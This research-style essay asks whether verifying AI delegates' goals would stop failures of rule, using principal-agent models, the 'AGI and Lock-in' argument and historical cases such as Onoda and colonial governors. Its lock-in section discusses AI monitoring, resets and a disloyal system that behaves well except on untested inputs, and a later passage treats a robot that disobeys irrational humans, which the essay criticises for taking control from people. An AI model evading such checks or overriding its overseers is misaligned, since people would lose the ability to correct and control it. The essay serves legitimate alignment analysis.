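# Loyal but mistaken delegates: the failures of rule that checking goals cannot prevent

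## The claim that readable goals would solve the problem of rule

The principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another and the two differ in what they want or know. Economists call the party who acts the agent and the other party the principal. Ross (1973), who set the problem out formally, included among his examples the relations between employer and employee and between the state and the governed. In a government, the principal is a ruler, whether one person or a body such as a party committee, and the agents are the ministers, governors, generals and clerks who carry out the ruler's wishes. "Delegate" is a plainer word for these agents, and it fits both people and AI systems.

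A ruler needs delegates because one person cannot collect the taxes of every province, command every garrison and hear every lawsuit. The delegates need discretion because nobody can write orders that cover every event. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that delegates are able to use their power for more purposes than they are permitted to. For example, a governor with enough soldiers to put down a revolt could use them to start one.

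### Inferring loyalty from conduct

The ruler sees little of what delegates do and less of why they do it. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) separates two forms of this problem. Under hidden action, the ruler cannot observe what the delegate does. The usual example is effort, which is a burden to the delegate and makes a good outcome more likely but not certain. Under hidden information, the ruler may see the action but lacks some fact on which the delegate acted, and so cannot tell whether the action was right. Arrow's example is a decentralised socialist economy, where each factory knows better than the planners how much it could produce. The factory has reason not to tell them, because a low target is easier to meet.

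In the formal version, the delegate picks an act *a* from a set *A*, and the outcome *x*(*a*, θ) depends on both the act and chance, θ. Ruler and delegate each have a utility function, a numerical measure of how much they value each result, and each tries to maximize its expected value. The ruler sees *x* but neither *a* nor θ, and so has to fix in advance a reward *s*(*x*) that depends only on the outcome. The delegate then chooses the act that is best for the delegate, given the reward and the effort required, so the ruler must design the reward with that choice in mind. Without θ this would not be difficult because, as Arrow points out, the ruler could work out the act from the outcome.

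Suppose that half of a king's governors are diligent and half are idle, and that a province revolts in one year out of ten under a diligent governor and in three years out of ten under an idle one. If a province revolts, the odds are three to one that its governor is idle, so a king who dismisses every governor after a revolt will dismiss a diligent man one time in four. A quiet year is weaker evidence, since about 44 per cent of the governors who have one are idle. These numbers are only an illustration, but any probabilities short of certainty would leave the king unsure. They also cover only idleness, and a governor who secretly favours a rival is harder to detect because he has good reason to govern well until he changes sides.

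Holmstrom (1979) showed that any additional information about the delegate's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. This helps explain why rulers pay for inspectors and auditors. Arrow adds social rewards and penalties, such as reputation and the professional ethics that people learn in training. But an inspector reports on conduct, and he is also a delegate whose loyalty the ruler can only infer.

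Readable goals would look like a solution because self-interest, Kolt writes, is the primary cause of agency problems among humans. A ruler who could look directly at a delegate's aims would not need to guess at them from revolts and audits. In the model, if the delegate values outcomes exactly as the ruler does, and minds effort only as much as the ruler would, the reward *s*(*x*) is unnecessary because the delegate already picks the act that seems best for the ruler.

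A loyal delegate's choice may only seem best, because it depends on beliefs about the world and about the ruler's wishes, and those beliefs can be wrong. Economists working in this tradition mostly set that possibility aside. According to Arrow, their theory assumes that both parties decide optimally within their constraints and that the transactions they intend take place. It therefore covers delegates who want the wrong thing but not those who make mistakes.

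### The lock-in argument

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, apply the idea of readable goals to regimes that AI systems would run. They conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursues fixed goals for millions of years. They mostly leave aside whether anyone is likely to do so.

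Delegates enter the argument because of how past regimes fell. Many states have lost power to coups and revolutions, and in some of these the people on whom the state relied, such as the army or the security forces, launched the coup or let it happen when they could have stopped it. Until now a regime has had only humans to delegate to. If AI systems that shared the regime's goals took over the critical functions, that route to collapse would close. The argument has four premises:

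1. An institution can give its AI delegates the institution's own goals.
2. Testing, inspection and resets keep those goals from drifting.
3. Delegates who share the institution's goals never take actions optimised to destabilise it.
4. The delegates still make accidental mistakes, but the institution notices these and corrects them.

So the institution lasts unless something from outside ends it. *AGI and Lock-in* deals separately with outside threats such as natural disasters, hostile humans and alien civilisations. The numbering of the steps is a reconstruction, because the paper spreads them over several chapters and states the fourth only in passing.

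The argument for premise 1 is that an AI could be a more dependable delegate than a person, for three reasons. First, designers who understood how to induce particular goals could build a system that pursues only one, whereas most humans will always care about survival, status or sex as well. Second, testers could put the system through many simulated crises. Third, since the system runs on a computer, supervisors could examine its internal computations and perhaps read its beliefs and intentions. Goal verification here means using both testing and inspection to establish what a delegate is really trying to achieve.

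Nobody can yet reliably read an AI system's goals. The 2023 paper said that humanity knew less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling people, and in 2026 Kolt still called it an open scientific question how to uncover what an AI agent knows. The 2023 paper nonetheless predicts a solution, given enough time and investment, partly because a dominant institution could settle for an easy version of the problem. Such an institution would need only human-level systems and, with no competitors to keep up with, could spend as much as it liked on studying each one.

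Premise 2 concerns whether goals that start out right will stay right. A working delegate has to learn, and learning might shift its goals if they have no clean boundary with the rest of its thinking, as seems to be the case in humans. The proposed safeguard is a reset, which no human ruler has had. It returns an AI delegate to an earlier state that the institution has already checked and trusts. The institution could reset a delegate often if its tasks are short, but a delegate on a long task, such as research, needs its accumulated experience, so copies with less of that experience would supervise it and re-test its motives along the way.

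The authors acknowledge that testing could miss a disloyal system that behaves well except on inputs the testers cannot produce, such as a very long history of events that would take too many resources to simulate. To catch such a system, they would supervise it whenever one of these inputs appears and inspect its internals. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to remove, though they admit they have no argument that rules out every source.

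Premise 3 rests partly on another chapter, about storage. With digital error correction and copies of everything important in many places, local accidents do little harm, and only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy the institution. A delegate would more or less have to intend that destruction to cause it, and delegates who share the institution's goals do not intend it.

### Malign and benign failure

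The argument does not need delegates who never fail. By its definition, an aligned system is, on average, at least as good at achieving the goal as an exceptionally competent human who strongly wants to achieve it. Such a system may still act suboptimally by accident, since the definition rules out only actions that aim to defeat the goal.

This contrast comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who distinguishes malign from benign failures. A benign failure occurs when a system performs badly in a situation it does not know how to handle. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. If a general marches his army into a marsh and it drowns, the failure is benign if he misjudged the ground and malign if the enemy paid him to do it. "Benign" describes the aim behind a failure, not the size of the loss, and Christiano accepts that benign failures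 can be catastrophic when the stakes are high enough, just as human incompetence can.

The stability of a regime depends so much on the difference between traitors and careless clerks because a traitor searches for the weak point. If one depot in a hundred has no guard, a careless clerk who starts a fire will start it in that depot about one time in a hundred, while a saboteur will go straight there. Removing the saboteurs is therefore a gain, even if the clerks remain as careless as before.

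This rests on a definition from Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned. An aligned assistant may also misunderstand an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or notice the side effect without realising that the operator would mind. Knowing more would make the assistant better at its job without making it more aligned.

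So even perfect goal verification would pass the assistant that bought apples, because an examiner who read its mind would find exactly the intention that the operator had hoped for. Christiano also lists the possibility that an aligned assistant builds an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, which is a problem for the lock-in argument. In the regime that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, AI systems help to test and design their own successors, so a loyal system's mistake at that point could produce a disloyal one.

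### The safeguards against mistakes

The paper proposes measures that could catch honest mistakes, although most were designed to counter drifting goals. The simplest is redundancy, in which several very similar systems do the same task and a majority vote settles their differences. For a high-stakes decision, the institution would start many copies of the original system, give each a different summary of the situation, with the evidence and arguments in a different order, and have them compare conclusions. The paper recommends voting as a remedy for drift that is effectively random, which leaves open whether it would help against an error that all the copies share.

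Supervisors spend much less time on a problem than the delegate they watch, and they check only that the results are acceptable. An AI researcher, for example, would need a supervisor's approval for every new design. The authors concede that supervisors may misjudge particular actions, and want them mainly to prevent catastrophic ones. A merely poor decision would presumably get through, and so might a disastrous one that looked ordinary at the time.

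A third safeguard comes closer to addressing honest error. The institution could keep one or more trusted minds as central interpreters of its goals. Supervisors could then check whether every other delegate has reasonably accurate beliefs about what the interpreters would say in various situations, and whether it is motivated to act on those beliefs. They can verify the beliefs by putting the same questions to the interpreters. To avoid a single point of failure, the institution could have several interpreters, who would settle their disagreements before anyone acted on them. The check on beliefs is limited, however, because a delegate may know precisely what the interpreters would order in a famine without knowing that there is one.

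Delegates could also ask for clarification. One that is trying to do what the interpreters want has a motive to do so when it meets a case it does not understand, whereas a delegate with its own version of the goal might not. But an aligned assistant can be wrong about when to ask, as Christiano notes, and a delegate that is confidently mistaken will not think to ask. Kolt notes that each request also burdens the principal and reduces the value of delegating.

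If all else fails, the institution can avoid hard cases by choosing options that are poor but certain not to be catastrophic, and by halting philosophical or even technological progress so that unfamiliar dilemmas rarely come up. The authors are especially confident about stability over millions of years on Earth because it is compatible with complete stagnation. Fewer novelties should also mean fewer mistakes, but they warn that an institution that halted progress too early might lack the means to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

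*AGI and Lock-in* says little about mistakes that slip past all of this. In its discussion of surveillance, it remarks that the institution and its AI systems would occasionally err, but that each time someone noticed a mistake, the system could adapt and make such mistakes less likely. This requires that somebody notice the mistake and that the institution survive it in good enough shape to learn from it. Both conditions are plausible for surveillance, where a serious attempt at overthrow would probably take many suspicious steps, so a watcher who misses one has further chances. They are less obviously met when the mistake is a decision to go to war. The argument also concerns only the institution's survival. A regime could last a very long time while its loyal delegates starved one province after another by mistake, and a ruler who cared about the provinces would count that as failure.

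From here on, this report assumes that premises 1 and 2 hold, so goal verification and resets work and every AI delegate wants only what the ruler wants. Premise 3 then holds for deliberate harm. Premise 4 is still open, because a delegate's goals don't determine how large its mistakes will be or whether anyone will catch them in time. The history of human rule offers evidence on both points, but using it requires separating honest errors from disloyal acts. The test for each failure is whether it would still have happened if the delegate had wanted exactly what the ruler wanted.

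## How to tell disloyalty from honest error

Suppose four tax collectors each work in a different village, and each village has just harvested 1,000 sacks of grain. The ruler wants a tenth of each harvest, so each collector should demand 100 sacks, but each demands 80.

One collector has taken a bribe from the largest landowner and recorded a harvest of 800 sacks. A second works from last year's register, which gives 800 because the village farmed fewer fields then. A third knows the harvest but applies the wrong rate. The ruler lowered the tax to eight per cent for villages that lost houses in a flood, and this collector thinks the reduction covers any village the water reached. The last has the right rate and has walked through the barns himself, but he guesses 800 sacks where a competent assessor would have seen 1,000.

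We can sort these cases with the substitution test, which means supposing that the collector had the ruler's goals, with all else unchanged, and working out whether the failure would still have happened. "All else" covers what the collector knows, how he reads his orders, how able he is and what everyone around him does. With the ruler's goals, the bribed collector would have sent the landowner away and demanded 100 sacks, so his failure is disloyalty. The other three would still have demanded 80, so their failures are honest errors, caused by stale information, a misread instruction and poor judgment respectively.

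The test classifies failures, not people. Suppose the bribed collector also has only last year's register, and would have written 800 without the bribe. He is corrupt, and the ruler may well punish him for it, but his failure still counts as honest error because he would have made the same demand if he had shared the ruler's goals. This is the right classification for a ruler who wants to know how much it would help to read his delegates' goals, since doing so would not have recovered any sacks in this village.

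Disloyalty and honest error can also combine to cause a failure. Suppose the treasury counts a shortfall as a failure only if it exceeds 15 sacks, and the bribe and the old register each cause a shortfall of 10 sacks. If the delegate had shared the ruler's goals, the shortfall would have been only 10 sacks, so the test classifies the failure as disloyalty, even though a new register would also have prevented it. A verdict of disloyalty therefore means that better goals would have been enough to prevent the failure, though other changes might have been enough too.

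### A model of the ruler's loss

To measure how much the ruler loses from each cause, which a yes-or-no test cannot do, let θ be the right action (in Arrow's model it stood for chance) and *a* the action the delegate takes. The ruler loses (*a* − θ)², so a demand that is off by 4 sacks causes four times the loss of one that is off by 2, and asking for too much is as bad as asking for too little. Real losses are rarely so symmetrical, but asking for too much does hurt a ruler, because peasants who hand over too much eat their seed corn or leave.

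The delegate's action is the right one plus whatever pushes it off course:

*a* = θ + *b* + *s* + *r* + *j*

Here *b* is the pull of the delegate's own aims, *s* the error from stale information, *r* the error from misreading and *j* the error from poor judgment. Suppose that the three honest errors are independent of one another and average zero, so that they are as likely to push a demand up as down. Squaring the sum produces the square of each term plus cross-products such as 2*bs*, and the cross-products average zero as well. The expected loss is then

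E[(*a* − θ)²] = *b*² + Var(*s*) + Var(*r*) + Var(*j*),

where the variance, Var, is the average of the squared error.

A collector who asks every village for three sacks too many and keeps the extra has *b* = 3. If the variances are 8 for stale information, 4 for misreading and 4 for judgment, the expected loss is 9 + 8 + 4 + 4 = 25. If the ruler could give him perfect goals, the loss would fall to 16, and the typical miss (the square root of the loss) would fall from 5 sacks to 4.

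These numbers are invented, and others would give different results. With *b* = 12, the loss is 160, and perfect goals would remove nine tenths of it. The model also treats disloyalty as constant, which fits embezzlers better than traitors, whose *b* may be zero until they change sides.

Some honest errors don't average out. Suppose the collector believes that the official sack is smaller than it is, and so asks for two sacks too few every year. This error, *m*, has the same direction every time, as does the bias from his greed, *b*. We therefore add the two before squaring, and the loss becomes (*b* + *m*)² plus the variances.

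With *b* = 3 and *m* = −2, the collector overcharges each village by one sack on average. Even with a perfect record of his demands, an auditor could work out only the sum *b* + *m*. That sum is the same for a collector who steals one sack and misreads nothing (*b* = 1, *m* = 0) and for an honest one whose misreading adds one sack (*b* = 0, *m* = 1).

Correcting only one of the collector's faults can make things worse. In this example his greed partly cancels his misreading, so the squared term is only 1. If he adopts the ruler's goals but is still mistaken about the sack, the term rises to 4 and the total loss rises from 17 to 20. If the ruler corrects only the mistake, the term rises to 9 and the total to 25. The loss falls to 16 only if the ruler fixes both. This depends on the two errors pointing in opposite directions, which they need not do, but it shows that better goals do not always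 produce better government.

### Why conduct is not enough

An auditor who assumes that the collector wants grain only for himself might try to separate *b* from *m* by looking at villages where the collector could not have kept any. If the collector still asks for two sacks too few there, the auditor would attribute the error to misreading. But a collector who was secretly sparing the poor would produce the same figures.

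Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some assumption of this kind is always necessary. Their paper is about AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching what they do. It describes a person by a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into behavior and contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The result is a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. The AI system observes π and tries to infer *R*.

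Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. The collector who always demands 80 sacks may want the full tax and be bad at getting it, want to spare the landowners and be good at that, or want nothing and act from habit. More observation would not settle the question, because the ambiguity remains even for an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

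Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation does not help an observer rule out the absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Among the simplest explanations of any conduct are a person who acts the same way whatever his goal, a perfectly rational person whose only goal is to do exactly what he does, and a perfectly self-defeating person whose goal is to avoid doing it. Reversing both the goals and the planner in any sensible account also produces one that fits equally well and is about as simple, so the same conduct can be explained as a loyal delegate's bungling or a traitor's efficiency. The argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with evidence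 about how intricate human biases are.

People nonetheless judge one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative" assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A historian who decides that a governor was corrupt rather than stupid also uses such assumptions. They may be very good, but they can still fail in everyday management. *The Principal's Theory of Mind* (Foss and Stea, 2013) gives the example of an employee who stares out of the window and may be either shirking or thinking hard.

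Looking inside a delegate can help tell disloyalty from error when its conduct does not. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob bets very confidently, and she calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. These two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

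But if Alice were a computer program, a reader of the code could tell which it was. One version estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. Anyone verifying an AI delegate's goals would have to solve that problem too. Behavioural tests, however many, would not replace inspecting the code unless the testers made assumptions of their own.

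### When the substitution happens

So far, the test has replaced the collector's goals at the moment he writes down the demand. For some failures, replacing them earlier changes the answer.

Suppose the collector has last year's register only because he didn't feel like riding to the capital for the new one. Substituting the ruler's goals for his own at the moment of decision would not help, because he would still have only the old register. But if he had held the ruler's goals since his appointment, he would have made the journey. In the terms of causal inference, substitution at the moment of decision measures the direct effect of his goals. Substitution from his appointment onward measures their total effect, which also includes their earlier effects on his knowledge, habits and skill.

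The difference can be large. In the earlier example, with a loss of 25, suppose that 5 of the 8 units of stale-information variance come from journeys the collector avoided. Replacing his goals only at the moment of decision removes *b*² and leaves a loss of 16. Replacing them from his appointment onward also removes those 5 units and leaves 11. A ruler who corrects the goals of someone already in office would gain the direct effect. A ruler who checks every candidate before appointing any would gain the total effect, but this is harder to estimate because it requires imagining years of a different career instead of one different decision. When the test holds all else fixed, it measures the direct effect unless otherwise stated.

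Laziness is therefore disloyalty when it affects the delegate's choice at the moment of decision, but if it operated earlier, it shows up only in the total effect. A delegate who skips a journey isn't always lazy, however. The collector could spend that week on other work for the ruler, so if the new register would change the demand by only two sacks, a collector with the ruler's goals might also stay at home.

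The two versions of the test can also give different results for wishful beliefs. Suppose a general who longs to be home before winter persuades himself that the enemy has abandoned a mountain pass, and marches his army into an ambush. When he decides to march, he sincerely believes the pass is empty, so giving him the ruler's goals at that moment would change nothing, and the failure counts as honest. But if he had never cared about getting home, he might have believed his scouts. Some wishful thinking would remain even with the right goals. A general who wants victory exactly as much as the ruler does may believe he will win just because he wants to, and neither version's change of goals would prevent that failure.

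Zeal is harder to classify, because a zealot seems the opposite of disloyal. Suppose a governor with orders to keep the peace hangs forty people after a riot, when the ruler would have fined them. If he thinks the ruler wants this, he has misread an instruction. But if he knows the ruler would prefer fines, and hangs the rioters because he cares more about order than the ruler does, he is disloyal under the test, since he would have fined them if he had the ruler's goals. This is true even if he would die for the ruler. "Disloyal" is an odd word for such a man, but the classification is correct for the purpose, because reading his goals would reveal the difference in time to appoint somebody else.

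We also have to specify whose goals change. Suppose the collector's register is old because a clerk in the capital sold the new one to the landowners. The collector made an honest error, but the clerk was disloyal. Replacing only the collector's goals would leave the village undertaxed. Replacing both men's goals would prevent this, and a regime that verified all its delegates would be making that change.

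### When the order itself was wrong

In a famine year, a ruler who wrongly believes that the granaries are full orders a tax of three sacks in ten. The collector understands the order, measures the harvest correctly and takes that share, and the village starves. This is the ruler's error, because the collector faithfully carried out a bad order. The substitution test rules out disloyalty, since the village would still have starved if the collector had shared all the ruler's goals. But the test alone does not show whether the error was the collector's or the ruler's. For that, one also has to ask whether the order, as the ruler meant it, was already a mistake.

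The answer is less clear if the collector could see that the village would starve. If he said nothing because officials who bring bad news tend to lose their posts, his silence was disloyal, since a collector who shared the ruler's goals would have spoken up. If he assumed that the ruler knew about the famine and had accepted the deaths, he misread the order. If he told the ruler that the village would starve and the ruler insisted, the error is the ruler's alone.

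Armstrong and Mindermann mention an argument by Milli and colleagues that a robot which best served a person's preferences should not blindly obey that person when he or she is irrational. They warn that such a robot would take control away from the person, and they admit that their formalism does not capture self-determination. Most rulers presumably want their subjects fed and also want to make the decisions themselves. A delegate that disobeys the ruler to feed the subjects, ignoring the ruler's wish to decide, has not really adopted the ruler's goals.

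Rulers also cause disloyalty by rewarding it. Foss and Stea describe how Dun and Bradstreet, which sold credit reports, paid its salespeople a bonus only when a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. Customers later sued, claiming that salespeople had misrepresented their usage to sell them larger subscriptions. If the claims were right, the salespeople were disloyal by the test, because people with the company's true interests at heart would not have done this. Yet Foss and Stea suggest that the managers who designed the bonus had failed to imagine how people would respond to it.

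The economist Brad DeLong puts more of the blame on the ruler. In a passage that Caplan quotes in *The Red Herring of Principal-Agent Problems*, DeLong argues that an experienced ruler knows that subordinates respond to incentives, can change those incentives, and so is responsible for the behaviour they produce. A leader who complains that intelligence reports have been too timid should know that his officials will take this as a request for reports that please him. An official who complies is still disloyal by the substitution test, since one who wanted the ruler to be well informed would have resisted. Either replacing the official's goals or having a better ruler would prevent this failure.

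### Delegates who all want the same thing

Economists usually explain contracts, incentives and monitoring by differences in goals and information, as Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025) do in their review *Agency Theory*. In *The principal's other problems*, Hendry (2002) instead considered agents who are honest and dutiful but not fully competent, which he called "honest incompetence", and principals who have trouble specifying what they want. He found that the predictions are essentially the same as in the standard theory, with one exception. He concluded that many effects that economists attribute to self-seeking may come from the agency relationship itself.

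A ruler can send inspectors to catch corrupt collectors taking bribes, or to find outdated registers that honest collectors are using. Pay that depends on results could also be useful in both cases, since a ruler can use a bonus for revenue to show an honest collector that revenue matters more than good relations with the villages. So a historian who finds a kingdom full of inspectors cannot conclude that its officials were thieves. But Hendry found agreement only between predictions, and he was writing about managers in firms. Being able to read officials' goals would still help a ruler far more if the officials were corrupt than if they were honest.

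Long before Hendry, Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) set out a theory of organisations in which no one is disloyal. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. The theory is about who should know what, and what rule each member should follow given what they know.

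Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, analyze a case with many enterprises and one scarce resource. Each enterprise manager knows the conditions in his own plant, and a resource manager knows how much of the resource is available. Groves and Radner ask the reader to picture each manager as a computer with limited capacity to communicate and compute, which an engineer has programmed for the good of the whole system. Output falls with the square of each error, much as in the loss model above.

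They then compare what the team can produce under different amounts of communication. With none, the resource manager can only divide the supply equally, although some plants could use far more of it than others. In the second case, the resource manager announces a price, and each enterprise replies with the quantity it would want at that price. This single exchange works as well as having the enterprises send the resource manager everything they know. Complete communication among all the managers works better still, but when there are many enterprises, the difference is a negligible share of the gain from communicating.

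Loyal managers lose output when they cannot talk, but short messages can recover most of it. This result depends heavily on the quadratic form of the production functions and on the assumption that managers follow the best rule for the information they have. Because of that assumption, the lost output reflects missing information rather than poor judgment. Groves and Radner also find that an enterprise manager who follows the team's best rule does not maximise his plant's profit at any common price, so an auditor who judged managers by their profits would mark him down.

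Finding the best rules is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved this in work that *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites. Radner had shown earlier that the best rules are linear if the cost function is quadratic and the uncertainty follows a normal distribution.

Those decisions are made once, but *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies teams that act over many steps. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action. The actions together change the state of the world, and all agents share a single reward. A central planner must work out in advance what each agent should do after every series of observations it might receive. The question is whether any such joint plan earns at least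 a given total reward.

For one agent that always sees the true state, a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For one agent with partial information, the best exact methods take exponential time. With two or more agents whose observations differ, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no polynomial-time method can solve it. Bernstein and colleagues expect any method to need doubly exponential time in the worst case, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

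An agent that makes one of two observations at each of ten steps can face 2,046 different histories. If it chooses between two actions after each history, it has 2 to the power of 2,046 possible plans, a number with 616 digits. A planner for two such agents must find a pair of plans that work together. A single agent can compress its history into one estimate of the state of the world, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that agents in a team generally lack such a summary. Each agent's best action also depends on what the others have seen and how they will respond.

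The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares on a huge grid and shows one to each agent. Without communicating, each agent names a coloured tile for its square, and the pair lose a point if the tiles break the rules, for instance by clashing where the squares touch. The agents can be certain of losing nothing only if they have agreed beforehand on a tiling of the whole grid that breaks no rules. Finding a perfect plan therefore means solving the tiling puzzle, which complexity theorists already knew to be this hard.

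Suppose two perfectly loyal governors on a long frontier must each commit troops before hearing what the other has seen. A much better joint plan could exist that nobody could have found in time, so it would be unfair to call their choice poor judgment. None of this difficulty comes from anyone's goals. However, the theorem covers only exact answers in the worst case and doesn't show how well a rough plan would do.

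The problem is easier in some cases. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that it drops to NP-complete when the agents together see the whole state and neither one's actions affect what happens to the other or what the other observes. If there is also a single shared goal and costs are uniform, it can be solved in polynomial time. A ruler can move closer to these cases by giving delegates provinces that have little to do with one another, though a famine or invasion that spreads between provinces would make them interdependent again.

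## Stale information

Hiroo Onoda, a second lieutenant in the Japanese army, kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, nearly 29 years after Japan surrendered. Three other soldiers held out with him, but one gave himself up in 1950 and the other two died in clashes. Leaflets and search parties brought news of the surrender, but Onoda took them for enemy tricks. He stopped only when his former commander came to Lubang and ordered him to.

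An inspector who could read Onoda's mind in any of those years would have found a soldier trying to carry out his orders. He stopped once he accepted that the orders had changed, which is good evidence that he was not fighting for the sake of fighting. His failure was an honest error by the substitution test, since a man who wanted exactly what Tokyo wanted, and believed what Onoda believed, would also have stayed in the jungle. Some other Japanese soldiers hid because they feared that the Allies would execute them, and a soldier who knew the war was over and hid for that reason was protecting himself.

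Onoda's case also shows that delivering the news may not be enough. An enemy who wanted him to stop fighting would have dropped the same leaflets, so he had some reason to doubt them. A delegate who is hard to fool with a forged message may also be slow to believe a genuine one.

### How orders go out of date

An order is stale if it was right when the ruler sent it and wrong by the time the delegate acts on it. To put a number on this, suppose the right action θ changes every month by a random amount that averages zero, has variance σ² and does not depend on earlier changes. The variances of independent changes add up, so after τ months θ will have moved by an amount with variance σ²τ. If the order was perfect when the ruler signed it, and the delegate follows it exactly, the expected loss is

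E[(θ<sub>t</sub> − θ<sub>t−τ</sub>)²] = σ²τ.

This is the stale-information term in the loss model. An order has to be four times as old for the typical miss to double.

When an order answers a report, τ covers both journeys and the time in between. If a governor's report takes two months to reach the capital, the ruler takes a month to decide and the reply takes two months to return, the governor acts on facts that are five months old. If the reply is a standing order and he follows it for a year, the age of those facts rises from 5 months to 17, and the average monthly loss over the year is 11σ².

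Real conditions often differ from this model. Predictable changes cause no loss, because a ruler can send the order for the spring sowing in winter. If conditions fluctuate around a steady average, the ruler can order whatever suits the average, and the loss never exceeds the ordinary variance, however slow the post is. Other conditions hardly change for years and then change completely. Jumps of 10 units, up or down, that come once in 100 months on average have the same variance per month as a steady drift with σ² = 1. They cause the same average loss, but most old orders are still perfect and a few are disastrous. Onoda's order, for example, was sound until the day Japan surrendered.

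The Battle of New Orleans is the best-known example of a battle fought on old news, but it is a weaker example than it looks. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814. On 8 January 1815, while the news was still crossing the Atlantic, British troops under Edward Pakenham attacked Andrew Jackson's lines near New Orleans. Pakenham died, and the British lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or missing, compared with 71 for the Americans.

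Pakenham's orders were still valid, as objectors usually point out, because the two countries remained at war until both governments had ratified the treaty in February. But a valid order can be stale if the ruler would no longer give it. The treaty restored the prewar borders, so London had much less to gain from taking New Orleans than when it sent the expedition. However, a government that doubted whether the Americans would ratify might have wanted to keep up the pressure. The British may have lost the chance to call off the attack because news arrived late, but the delay doesn't explain why the attack failed.

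### Command or discretion

A ruler can avoid stale orders by letting the delegate decide on the spot. The delegate sees the current θ, but his choice differs from it by *b* because his aims differ from the ruler's. The ruler then loses *b*² instead of the σ²τ he would lose by sending orders, so letting the delegate decide is better whenever *b* is smaller than the square root of σ²τ. If σ² = 1 and τ = 5, that threshold is about 2.2. The ruler loses 5 by sending orders, 4 by letting a delegate with *b* = 2 decide, and 9 by letting one with *b* = 3 decide.

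Slow mail therefore forces a ruler to tolerate a good deal of disloyalty. Hill, in *The Agency Problem of Empire*, a working paper on British colonial governors, reports that a 44-day voyage from London to the Cape was remarkably fast in 1857, so a question and its answer took about three months. Before steam, an exchange with India could take two years. Phelan (2018), in *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española*, a translation of a 1960 article, writes that an exchange of letters between Spain and its colonial officials took one to two years. If σ² is still 1, discretion is better up to a bias of 1.7 at the Cape and 4.9 in India under sail.

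Giving discretion to a man like Sir Bartle Frere, the British governor at the Cape, was dangerous. In Hill's account, Frere and a colleague, Theophilus Shepstone, falsified their reports in 1878 to make the Zulu king look like a threat to the colony of Natal. The war that followed killed thousands of Zulus and more than a thousand British troops, and cost the British government £4.9 million. Hill thinks that Frere may have wanted a larger colony, a reward for success or the approval of settlers looking for cheap land, any of which would count as a large *b*.

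If goal verification works, *b* = 0, and the ruler can safely let delegates decide everything that depends on local facts. Suppose half of a king's governors are loyal and half have *b* = 4, and he can't tell which are which. If he gave them all discretion, he would lose 8 on average, so he sends them all orders and loses 5. If he could read their goals and replace the disloyal half, he could give every governor discretion and lose nothing.

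The substitution test misses this benefit of verifying goals because it counts a loyal governor's failure under a stale order as honest error. But the king sent that order only because some other governor might have been disloyal. Verifying everyone's goals would have changed what the king did and so indirectly prevented the loyal governor's error.

### What the delegate on the spot cannot see

A governor who knows the current state of his province may still have badly outdated information about the capital. Suppose the right action depends on local facts, which drift with a variance of σ² = 1 a month, and on central facts, such as the state of the treasury, which drift with a variance of 0.5 a month. With the journeys above, an order from the capital relies on local facts that are five months old and central facts that are two months old, so the loss is 5 + 1 = 6. A loyal governor with the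 latest dispatch knows the current local facts and relies only on central facts that are two months old, so the loss is 1.

Perfect goals do not remove that last unit, but this does not favor command, because an order would have taken just as long to arrive. Command becomes better only if the capital sends orders without the news that prompted them. If the governor hears nothing from the capital, his information about it gets a month older every month, and after a year he also loses 6. So a ruler who grants wide discretion has to keep sending information, including secrets he might prefer not to put on a ship.

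Delegates can also have outdated information about one another, and discretion makes this worse. Suppose two governors need to take matching actions, and each adjusts to local events by an independent random amount with variance 4. The gap between their actions then has a variance of 8. If both had followed a fixed plan, their actions would have matched, although the plan might have suited neither province.

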